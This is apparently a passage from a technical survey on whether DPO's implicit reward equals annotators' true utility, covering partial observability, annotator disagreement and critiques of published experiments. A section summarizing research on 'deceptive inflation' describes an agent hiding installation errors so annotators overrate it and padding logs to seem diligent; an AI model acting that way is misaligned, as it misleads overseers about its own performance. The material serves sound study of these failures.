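The implicit reward difference equals the true utility difference in two simple cases. In the first, the hidden part of the utility is the same for every response to a prompt, so it only changes the prompt constant. In the second, the annotator can work out the hidden part exactly from the visible part, and so knows the full utility.

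The implicit reward can be wrong even when annotators are right about utility on average. Suppose that half of the programs that look like A leak passwords and half are clean, and that annotators know this but cannot tell which are which. They estimate the hidden part of the utility at −1, so both kinds of program look worth 0, the same as a refusal. The leaky programs are actually worth −1 and the clean ones +1. The average is right, but DPO gives both kinds the same implicit reward, so it does not train the policy to prefer the clean ones.

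### Hiding failures and showing off successes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what follows from this for an agent that acts over several steps. The agent passes through a sequence of states s, and the return G(s), the total reward along the sequence, plays the part of the utility. The annotator sees only observations o and holds a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that might lie behind them. The annotator's estimate of the return is

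$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

and choices follow Bradley-Terry with this estimate in place of the utility. If each sequence always produces the same observations, a learner that ignores the problem recovers the estimate, up to a constant, and takes it for the return.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers below are made up for illustration. The annotator sees only the log and believes that one in three clean logs hides a failure.

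| What happened | Log | True return | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left the package alone | Clean | 0 | −1 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Clean | −3 | −1 |

DPO would rate the hidden failure 1 higher than the visible one, although its true utility is 1 lower. It would also treat the hidden failure as no worse than leaving the package alone. An annotator who thought that more than two in three clean logs hid a failure would rank the two failures correctly.

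An annotator who is too suspicious of quiet logs can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 2 with a quiet log and 1 with a long one, and that a failed installation is worth 0. If the annotator believes that a quiet log means success only a quarter of the time, they value it at 0.5. They then prefer the long log by 0.5, although it is worse by 1 when both installations succeed, and the agent learns to produce long logs to show that it did the work.

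Lang and colleagues name both failures. A policy's overestimation is the average amount by which the estimate exceeds the true return, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. Underestimation is the average amount by which the estimate falls below the true return, calculated the same way. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation and a higher average estimate, and *overjustification* if it has less underestimation and a lower average true return.

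Their main theorem is that a policy that is optimal for the estimate but not for the true return must show at least one of the two, compared with any truly optimal policy that isn't optimal for the estimate. The reason is simple arithmetic. The estimate minus the true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the other one raises the average estimate and lowers the average return, so the difference between them grows. Either overestimation went up, which makes it deceptive inflation, or underestimation went down, which makes it overjustification. (The word "deceptive" describes the effect on the annotator. The theorem doesn't need the agent to intend anything.)

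### How far this carries over to DPO

The theorem concerns reward learning followed by unrestricted optimization. Lang and colleagues extend it to DPO through a result by Hejna and Sadigh on inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes DPO. These methods converge to a policy that is optimal for the implicit reward that best fits the annotators' choices. When annotators compare complete responses, replacing U with the annotator's estimate of it in the proof of equality gives the recovered reward directly.

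The KL penalty changes the theorem slightly, because DPO's policy maximizes the estimate minus the penalty. The comparison is with the policy that maximizes the true return minus the same penalty. The penalty cancels when the two scores are subtracted, so the difference between the estimate and the return still grows, which means overestimation still rises or underestimation still falls. But the two definitions also require a higher estimate or a lower return, and with the penalty, those conditions hold only for the estimate and return after the penalty is subtracted.

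Chance is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an agent writes a command and a server then either accepts it (a return of 1) or rejects it (a return of 0). The agent's text is the same in both sequences, so they have the same log-probability ratio and the same implicit reward, although their returns differ. When luck affects the outcome for an agent that uses tools, the implicit reward therefore can't equal the return of a sequence, even if the annotator sees everything.

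The result also requires that a response look the same to annotators in every comparison. If each annotator reads a random excerpt of a long answer, the estimate of its utility changes from one comparison to the next. This distorts the recovered utility difference, just as judging errors that vary between comparisons do.

### If the annotator's beliefs are known

A developer who knew what annotators believed could try to correct for it. The choices reveal **B**G, the estimate for each observation, and the developer has to work back to G. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return up to a constant and an element of the set

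$$\ker \mathbf{B}\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

which they call the ambiguity. The kernel of **B** contains every change to the return that leaves all the annotator's estimates unchanged. The image of Γ contains every return that some assignment of rewards to individual states can produce. If only the zero function is in both sets, the choices determine the return up to a constant.

In the software example, we can learn only the average value of a clean log, −1, from the choices. Returns of −3 for a hidden failure and 0 for leaving the package alone give this average, but so do returns of +3 for a hidden failure and −3 for leaving the package alone. The second pair would make hiding errors the agent's best option, and no amount of data can rule that pair out, even with a perfect model of the annotator's beliefs.

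Shared structure can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a leak lowers utility by the same amount in every program, and annotators assign a probability of 0 to a leak in code from a trusted library and 1/4 in code from an unknown author. If the two programs are otherwise equal and annotators' choices imply that the trusted one has 0.5 more expected utility, a leak must lower utility by 2. Dividing by 1/4 also magnifies mistakes. If the annotators actually believed the probability was 1/5, their choices would imply a gap of 0.4, and a developer who assumed 1/4 would estimate the loss at 1.6. Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes a proportionally small error in the return, but the multiplier can be large if different returns lead annotators to nearly the same estimates.

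In principle, DPO could also use a known belief. The loss would replace each implicit reward with its average over the responses the annotator thinks possible, and the proof of equality would then apply to those averages. Computing them requires the log-probability of every response the annotator might have in mind, which is feasible only in small examples. Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a separate reward model in four tiny simulated tasks. Learning with the correct belief model found the optimal policy in three of them, while ordinary reward learning found it in none. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted some remaining ambiguity in that task.

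The belief matrix describes real annotators poorly because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by features instead. Each outcome has features to some degree, and its utility is a weighted sum of them. The annotator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present.

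Suppose working code is worth 2 and secure code is worth 1. An annotator sees three programs and believes they have these features.

| Program | Believed to work | Believed to be secure | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The gap between programs 1 and 2 gives working code a weight of 2. The gap between programs 2 and 3 is 0.3 for a change of 0.3 in believed security, which gives security a weight of 1. These weights apply to the true features of any program, even if the annotator was wrong about the security of all three. The weight on security can be recovered because the annotator's beliefs about security are known and vary between programs. If the annotator had believed every program to be equally secure, the choices would not reveal that weight.

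Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback determines the utility of every possible outcome. A model is complete if each outcome's true features are a linear combination of the annotator's believed features for some set of observations. Their main results assume that annotators report numerical estimates. If annotators make pairwise choices instead, the linear combination must be of differences between believed features.

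They also show that the assumed features can differ from the annotator's own. A richer set works if a linear map translates it into the annotator's features in a way that is consistent with the annotator's beliefs. They suggest, without experiments, taking such features from the internal representations of a large language model. This leaves open the hard part, which is specifying the features of each outcome. A model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but specifying how much goodness each outcome contains would require already knowing the utility.

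### When annotators want different things

Now suppose that everyone sees the whole response but people disagree about it. For 60% of people, A is better than B by 3, and for the other 40% it is worse by 6. The mean difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so B is better on average. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, A wins a share

$$0.6\,\sigma(3)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)=0.573$$

of the comparisons, and DPO recovers the log-odds of that share, +0.29.

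| Difference for 60% of people | Difference for 40% of people | Mean difference | Recovered difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −6 | −0.6 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −60 | −22.2 | 0.29 |

The sigmoid is almost linear near zero, so pooling mild preferences does little harm. Far from zero it flattens, so strong preferences of different sizes produce almost the same choices. An annotator with a utility difference of −6 already chooses B 99.8% of the time, and a difference of −60 can hardly raise that. When preferences are strong, the pooled choices therefore mostly reflect how many annotators prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it.

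*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. The paper gives the example of an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so their feedback teaches it to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but low-income students may lose their place at college as a result.

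Their main theorem is that, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs, the rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit to such data rank the responses by *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is its probability of winning against a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for DPO and for any distribution D from which the dataset's responses are drawn.

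The proof takes only a few lines. Let p(a, c) be the pooled probability that a beats c, with ties against itself counted as one half. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from D, setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every response a,

$$\sum_c D(c)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big)=\sum_c D(c)\,p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r̂(a), the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher implicit reward.

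This determines the order of the implicit rewards but not their sizes. With three or more responses, pooled choices usually violate the triangle condition even if each person's choices satisfy it. The sizes are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order agrees with average utility when each person's deviation from the average is drawn independently for every response from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary differences in taste might meet this condition, but a response that is harmless to most people and very bad for a few violates it, because opinions about that response vary much more than opinions about the alternatives.

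### The other responses in the dataset matter

Borda count depends on the competition. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people.

| Response | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility. When responses 1 and 2 are drawn equally often, DPO ranks response 2 first if response 3 makes up 2% of the draws, but ranks response 1 first if response 3 makes up 4%. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and the data are unlimited.

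They checked how often this could happen with real disagreement, using 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They used the answers to estimate utilities for groups with different political leanings, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. The data are survey answers, not language model responses, and the utilities come from a fitted choice model, but the results suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

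Shirali and colleagues also argue that DPO promotes mediocrity. In their example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. DPO's implicit reward for a medium summary is only 0.013 above that for a long one, which looks more like indifference than promotion, and the policy mostly loses the information that people care about length. Optimizing for average utility at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of long over medium by 28, whereas DPO lowers them by about 12%.

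### Why no method can recover the average from pooled choices

A better loss function can't solve the problem, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same pooled choices. The 60–40 population, whose mean utility difference is −0.6, produces the same choices as a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from such data. Their proof assumes that each person always picks their preferred response. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice model, including Bradley-Terry.

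Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by Bradley-Terry with consistency k, so the largest possible difference is k in Bradley-Terry units. If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

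$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10.

The bound comes from a construction in which 1% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 99% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.004. With k = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly in half, so no method can identify the special response. Its average utility is 0.010, and that of the others is 0.004. The ratio is 2.5, but the difference is only 0.03 in Bradley-Terry units, so a large distortion can occur with a small error in the recovered difference. For measuring utility differences, the 60–40 example is much worse, with an error of 0.89.

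DPO does worse than this bound. Without a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the bound. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. In the example that shows this growth, almost all comparisons involve one response that the reference policy hardly ever produces. DPO fits those comparisons well, but as a result it fits the two responses that the policy has to choose between less well.

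Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy can beat more than half the time, attains the lower bound regardless of how the dataset's pairs were sampled. This is a strong argument for Nash learning if the aim is a policy that serves people well on average. But Nash learning doesn't help measure utility, because in the version with a KL penalty, a response's log-probability ratio is proportional, up to a constant, to its margin of victory over the policy's own responses.

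### Detecting disagreement without knowing who is who

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which fits a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts that a beats b with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

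where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation in utility that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together, so the method noticed the mixture without being told of it.

The spread can also be used to score responses cautiously. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. A second version of the method, which scored each response by the low end of its range, did so on 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower.

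But it doesn't recover the average. In the 60–40 example, A wins 57% of comparisons, and Φ exceeds one half only if μ(A) is greater than μ(B). The fitted means therefore rank A above B, the same wrong order as DPO's implicit rewards.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that we can know that opinions vary about A and about B without knowing whether the same people like both. Their method learns a set of complete reward functions, which should include one for each group. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, at each one discarding the candidate functions that get it wrong, until only one is left. It then repeats this with new shuffles. The supporting theorem assumes that choices contain no randomness. Under Bradley-Terry, people sometimes choose the worse response, and such a choice could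 look like the opinion of another group.

### What extra information helps

Rankings of three or more responses give more information than pairs because they connect several judgements by one person. If half of people rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. Full rankings distinguish the divided population from the random one, since B never comes first in the divided one. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify hidden types of annotator. They aren't always sufficient, because people who never deviate from their own ranking reveal nothing about the size of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes some extensions of DPO that alternate between estimating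 each annotator's type and training a policy for each type.

Asking the same person twice also helps distinguish differences between people from a weak preference they all share. In the 60–40 example, two different people disagree about A and B 48.9% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 5.6% of the time. If everyone preferred A by 0.29, both figures would be 48.9%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between the two rates measures exactly how much average answers vary from person to person. It also shows that only an option to abstain can reveal how many people had no preference and picked an answer because the form required it.

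Asking annotators the same question twice shows that they disagree with each other, but not how strongly. If the minority's difference were −60 instead of −6, the 5.6% would only fall to 5.4%. The method also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, which is false if annotators remember what they said.

Response times could measure how strong a preference is when choices can't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility difference until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. The model's choice probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, and it predicts faster decisions when preferences are stronger. By the standard formula, someone with a utility difference of 6 takes 55% as long to decide as someone with a difference of 3, and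 someone with a difference of 60 takes about 6% as long. The method assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before deciding. When applied to language models, it would also have to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading.

Shirali and colleagues correct DPO directly, using pairs of labels from the same person. If m is the mean utility difference and v its variance across people, then for mild disagreement the pooled frequency is roughly

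$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,v.$$

DPO keeps only the first term. The paper's correction estimates v from the paired labels and adds the second term. This moved the policy towards the optimum in the paper's simulation, but the correction is an approximation for small disagreements. In the 60–40 example, the corrected loss is lowest at a difference of about −1.3, which has the right sign but is twice the right size. Training that started from zero would first move in the wrong direction.

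The mean utility difference can be recovered exactly if one person of every type labels every pair. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the odds that all K people chose A are e raised to the sum of their differences when they all agree. Dividing the log-odds among unanimous pairs by K therefore gives the mean difference. For example, if three people have a difference of 3 and two have −6, the sum is −3 and the mean is −0.6. But this panel agrees only about once in 9,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that recovers the optimal policy and depends on the responses only through the policies must discard every pair on which people disagree.

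The recommended alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the models, relabel the data with the average, and run DPO on the new labels. To preserve the sizes of the reward differences, the new labels would have to be drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities rather than always favoring the response with the higher average reward. When each person supplies only a few labels, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model to infer a new person's reward from a handful of their comparisons.

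Averaging people's utilities requires a common unit, and their choices don't provide one. Suppose one person prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 1, so the mean utility difference is zero. If the first person chooses carefully, with T = 0.5, and the second carelessly, with T = 2, their separate Bradley-Terry differences are 2 and −0.5. These average to 0.75 in favour of A only because the person who prefers A chooses more carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that doing without a separate reward model doesn't settle how to combine people's preferences. Recording who made each choice lets annotators be weighted separately, but someone still has to decide how much each person's utility should count.

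## Experiments in which the utility is known

Ordinary preference data can show whether an implicit reward predicts people's choices, but not whether it equals the utility behind them, because nobody can observe that utility. A direct test of equality therefore has to start from a known utility. The researcher assigns each response a numerical utility, samples preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model using those utilities, trains with DPO on the labels alone, and compares the implicit reward differences with the differences in assigned utility. The utilities can come from a formula or from an existing reward model used in place of annotators. They can also be measurements, like the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected, although measured values may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale.

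### Eight solutions to each of 450 problems

Mohsin and colleagues offer such a test as evidence for their lemma. They took 150 problems from each of three mathematics datasets (DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet) and had a language model attempt each problem eight times, using a different strategy each time, such as working backwards from the goal, checking every step or trying numerical examples. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave each of the resulting 3,600 chains of reasoning a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the utility. It also set the weights of correctness, efficiency and coherence in that score.

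Training used 5,830 pairs in two stages. The 3,150 pairs in the first stage compared the highest-scoring chain for each problem with each of the other seven. The 2,680 pairs in the second stage included chains that the model had revised after a low score. The paper describes the second-stage pairs as comparisons between two attempts at the same strategy, but 1,989 of them compare two original chains, and each problem has only one original chain per strategy. Most second-stage pairs must therefore compare different strategies, as the first-stage pairs did.

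The trained models' accuracy was 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher on held-out problems from the same three datasets. Mohsin and colleagues also report an R-squared of 0.97 between the implicit reward and the judge's score, and conclude that DPO recovers the utility up to a constant for each prompt. The design meets one of the proof's conditions, because comparing every chain with the best one connects all eight chains for a problem.

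### Why a correlation does not show equality

R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line function of another accounts for. Any straight line counts, so if every implicit reward were ten times the judge's score, R-squared would be 1 even though every difference would be ten times too large. Measuring the fit to a line with its slope fixed at 1 would test equality, but the paper calls its result a "strong linear correlation" and gives no slope. Its list of contributions gives nearly the same figure for a different claim, that preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model.

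A slope of 1 is unlikely because the labels always favor the higher-scoring chain, whereas under Bradley-Terry each chain in a pair with these scores would win about half the time. The table gives the score gaps in the first-stage pairs.

| Dataset | Average gap | Bradley-Terry win rate at that gap | Largest gap | Bradley-Terry win rate at that gap | Win rate in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
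| DeepMath | 0.204 | 55% | 0.759 | 68% | 100% |
| HARDMath2 | 0.320 | 58% | 0.750 | 68% | 100% |
| ProofNet | 0.119 | 53% | 0.684 | 66% | 100% |

(The average over all three datasets is 0.214. The main text of the paper gives 0.35, which may be the gap between the best and worst chains.)

If the judge had scored the same chains from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, with the thresholds for choosing pairs scaled to match, the same chains would have won. The labels, the trained model and the R-squared would have been identical, but the slope would have been a tenth as large. A slope of 1 on either scale would therefore be a coincidence. Suitable weights could have made the loss depend on the sizes of the utility gaps, but the paper defines no weights and states the ordinary DPO loss, even though it calls its training "utility-weighted".

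The straight line may seem odd, because with one-sided labels the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap. It may have appeared because the model can predict the judge's scores only imperfectly. If the model's errors were as large as the noise in the judge's rescoring, they would have the same effect as noise drawn anew for each label. Predicted gaps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would then lead to implicit reward differences of 0.65, 1.34 and 2.90. These lie almost on a straight line, so R-squared would be close to 1, but the slope would be about 13 or 14.

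The training loss would give a rough check on the slope. If every implicit reward difference equalled its score gap, the average loss on the first-stage pairs would be about 0.60. A lower loss requires larger differences. If the loss had ended at 0.30, for instance, the average implicit reward difference in favour of the winner would have been at least 1.05, about five times the average score gap.

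### Which chains, and what happened to the prompt constant

The lemma allows a different constant for each problem, so it predicts 450 parallel lines instead of one. Suppose an easy problem has chains that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a hard one has chains that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the implicit rewards are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for both. Every difference between chains for the same problem is exactly right, but if all six points go into one plot, R-squared is only 0.07. Mohsin and colleagues do not explain whether they removed the constants before computing their R-squared. If they didn't, a value of 0.97 would be surprising even if the implicit reward differences exactly equaled the utility differences, unless the problems were about equally hard.

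Removing the constants can, however, make the fit look better than it is. If a regression fits a separate intercept for every problem, R-squared usually includes the variation those intercepts explain. Implicit rewards that varied mainly between problems would then give a high R-squared even if they were nearly unrelated to the scores of the chains within each problem. The useful R-squared is computed after subtracting each problem's average from both the implicit rewards and the scores.

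The paper also does not specify whether the plotted chains were in the training data, and a model with billions of weights can learn the order of its training chains without learning what makes a chain good. On held-out problems, the models trained on the first stage ordered the eight strategies with a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.71, whereas an R-squared of 0.97 would normally go with one of about 0.98. The two results may not conflict, since the model may have ordered the strategies by something other than its implicit reward, but the lower correlation makes it risky to assume that the 0.97 holds for new problems.

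The two stages may also have used different reference policies. The second stage started from the first stage's model. If that model was also the second stage's reference, an implicit reward computed against it would leave out everything learned in the first stage, and one computed against the original model would mix the results of two different losses.

### How good the judge's scores are

The utility in this experiment is the judge's score, so even an exact match would not show that the judge was right. Across all 3,600 chains, the scores correlate at 0.85 with solution quality, which Mohsin and colleagues measured by correct answers on DeepMath and HARDMath2 and by expert ratings on ProofNet. The correlation ranges from 0.71 for the numerical strategy to 0.88 for step-by-step reasoning. At the overall correlation, a linear fit to the scores leaves about 28% of the variance in quality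 unexplained.

The two correlations also do not determine how strongly the implicit reward correlates with quality. If the implicit reward has an R-squared of 0.97 with the score, and the score has a correlation of 0.85 with quality, the correlation between implicit reward and quality could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.93.

Part of the 0.85 may come from the judge scoring easy problems high and hard ones low, which is irrelevant to choosing between two chains for the same problem. But the judge can evidently distinguish between such chains too. On DeepMath, the highest-scoring chains were correct 68.7% of the time and the others 51.2%, and the gap on HARDMath2 was similar. The scores are therefore a reasonable measure of quality, and the experiment's bigger weakness is that the labels omit the sizes of the score differences.

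### Drawing labels with the wrong link

Kallus did draw labels at random from a known reward. In his synthetic experiment, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers and has ten possible responses, to which the reference policy gives equal probability. A small neural network with random weights defines a "teacher" policy, and the reward is ten times the log of the teacher's probability for a response divided by the reference probability. The trained policies have the same architecture as the teacher, which should make the reward realizable. For a reward difference of u, the first response wins with probability

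$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

It is as if half the annotators added s to the difference and the other half subtracted it. At s = 0 the link is the sigmoid of 4u, and it departs further from a sigmoid as s grows. The table shows what DPO would recover from unlimited labels on each pair separately.

| True reward difference | Recovered, s = 0 | Recovered, s = 1.5 |
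|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.69 |

Even with the right link, the correct slope here is 4, because the labels are four times as decisive as the reward's unit implies. With s = 1.5, no slope is correct, because a reward difference of 2 comes out more than eleven times as large as a difference of 1.

Kallus trained on 1,000 comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, policies trained with DPO or with the practical, logistic-loss version of RSPO, the ranking method, earned less reward. OSPO, which estimates the link by smooth regression, did best at every value of s. PSPO, which refits a rising curve, was less sensitive to s than DPO but did worse than OSPO.

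These results support the claim that a wrong link harms DPO. They don't test whether implicit reward differences equal true utility differences, because he scored each policy by its average reward after adjusting it to a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference. When the divergence is fixed, the scale of the implicit rewards doesn't affect the score, so a policy whose differences were all four times too large would score the same as one whose differences were correct.

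In a second experiment, Kallus had a language model, a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, write two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and scored them with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. He then rescaled the score differences to have a standard deviation of 1 and drew labels with the same kind of link, but without the factor of 4. He set DPO's β to 1, so when s = 0 the implicit reward differences should equal the rescaled score differences, and the experiment could have tested for a slope of 1.

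The equality would probably have failed here because training was so short. It ran for 100 steps of four pairs each, with one weight update every four steps, so DPO saw at most 400 of the 5,000 pairs and made 25 updates, which is unlikely to bring the loss near its minimum. The experiment again measured reward at a fixed KL divergence, this time 0.5, averaged over four runs and estimated on 64 prompts. The methods performed similarly under the sigmoid link, but DPO fell behind as the link moved away from the sigmoid. The practical version of RSPO was the most stable alternative.

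The wrong links also distorted utility differences less in this experiment. Without the factor of 4, a shift of 1.5 turns true differences of 1 and 2 into 0.62 and 1.36. Most of that error is a similar proportional shrinkage of both differences, which adjusting to a fixed KL divergence removes. Kallus advises reading the results only qualitatively.

### Training on exact choice probabilities

The controlled experiments of Shi and colleagues come closest to the proof's assumption of unlimited labels. The known utility is a reward model that scores harmlessness, and the policy is GPT-2 Large. For each pair, they weighted the loss for each possible outcome by its true Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the reward model, instead of sampling a winner. This gives the population loss for each pair, so chance in sampling labels and one-sided labels can't distort the result. The pairs came from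 the current policy as it improved, with 10,000 prompts for training and another 2,000 for evaluation.

Shi and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4 and compared this online form of DPO with RLHF, using three random seeds. If the policy can express the reward, both methods have the same optimum at every scale, but RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale rose. They explain this with a theorem showing that the gradients of the two objectives differ by a term that grows with the reward's range and with the squared error in the implicit reward differences. The term vanishes when those differences are exactly right, so RLHF's advantage suggests that the implicit reward differences contained errors.

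The RLHF runs minimized the squared gap between the implicit reward difference and the true reward difference, instead of using the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. The comparison is therefore more informative than it looks, because both methods fit the same differences on pairs from their own policies, RLHF with a squared loss and the other with a logistic loss.

Take a pair whose reward difference is 1 before scaling. At the start of training, the pull on the implicit reward difference under DPO is p − 1/2, where p is the probability that the better response wins:

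| Reward scale | Target difference | DPO's initial pull | Curvature of DPO's loss at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.018 |

From the first row to the last, the target moves ten times further away, but the pull becomes only about five times stronger. The loss also becomes much flatter around the target, so training takes longer to cover the last part of the distance. Under the squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the distance and the curvature stays the same.

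The policy also has to change much more at larger scales. Shi and colleagues appear to have used β = 0.1. With that value, the odds of the better response in this pair should rise by a factor of about 55 at the smallest scale and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at the largest. Three rounds of training may not have been enough, in which case early stopping shrank the large differences even though the labels were perfect.

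Shi and colleagues don't report a slope either. The squared loss in their RLHF runs is the error needed to test equality, and computing it for the DPO policies would have shown directly how far their implicit rewards were from the true utility differences.

### What a decisive test would measure

The slope comes first. For each prompt, one subtracts the average utility and the average implicit reward of the responses under comparison. Writing Ũ and r̃ for what remains, the slope is

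$$b=\frac{\sum \tilde U\,\tilde r}{\sum \tilde U^{2}},$$

with the sums over all responses to all prompts. Equality requires b = 1. A simple control is to double every utility, draw new labels and train again. The implicit reward differences should double. If they barely change, their size comes from something other than the labels, such as how long training ran.

The test needs utilities on a suitable scale. A Bradley-Terry label is most informative about the slope when the true difference is about 2.4. It carries about 39 times less information when the difference is 0.214, the average in the first-stage pairs of Mohsin and colleagues. Even if they had drawn labels at random for all 3,150 of those pairs and the slope had been the only unknown, its standard error would have been about 0.12. Multiplying the scores by eight before drawing the labels would have raised the average difference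 to 1.7 and made the test much more precise.

The overall slope can be near 1 even when the relationship is curved, with small differences underestimated and large ones overestimated, so the slope should also be computed separately for small, medium and large differences. These separate slopes would reveal a wrong link function and the slow convergence of large differences.

The intercept for each prompt is a separate check. If the implicit reward differences are right for all responses, the intercept must be −β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(U/β) over the reference policy's responses. When the utility is known, one can estimate that average from fresh samples. This is practical with β near 1, but at β = 0.1 a few excellent responses dominate the average, and a sample may contain none of them. If the measured intercept is lower than −β log Z(x), probability has moved to responses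 outside the comparisons. In the example from Song and colleagues, 63% of the probability went to a response the reference policy never produces. The slope among the compared responses would still be exactly 1, and the error would appear only in the intercept.

The last quantity is the typical error in the difference for pairs not used in training, both new responses to old prompts and responses to new prompts. This error can be large even when the slope is 1. If true differences have a standard deviation of 2 and the implicit reward adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, the slope is still 1, but about a quarter of pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

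Simulations by Pukdee and colleagues showed that some of this error is unavoidable when labels are limited. Training a separate reward model on the same labels would help separate the part of DPO's error that comes from the labels from the part that comes from using a policy to store the utility.

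## Tests on held-out preferences

When the true utility is unknown, researchers use a weaker test. They train the model on one set of annotators' choices, then count how often it ranks the two responses in held-out pairs as the annotators did. Most of the evidence from real preference data comes from tests of this kind.

### Two kinds of accuracy

A DPO-trained policy offers two ways to order a pair. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people chose has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which it has the higher probability under the trained policy. The trained odds combine the reference odds with the effect of the utility difference, so the two orders can disagree in either direction:

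| Reference probability, chosen and rejected | Trained probability, chosen and rejected | Order by implicit reward | Order by policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.010 | 0.004 and 0.008 | Right | Wrong |
| 0.010 and 0.001 | 0.008 and 0.004 | Wrong | Right |

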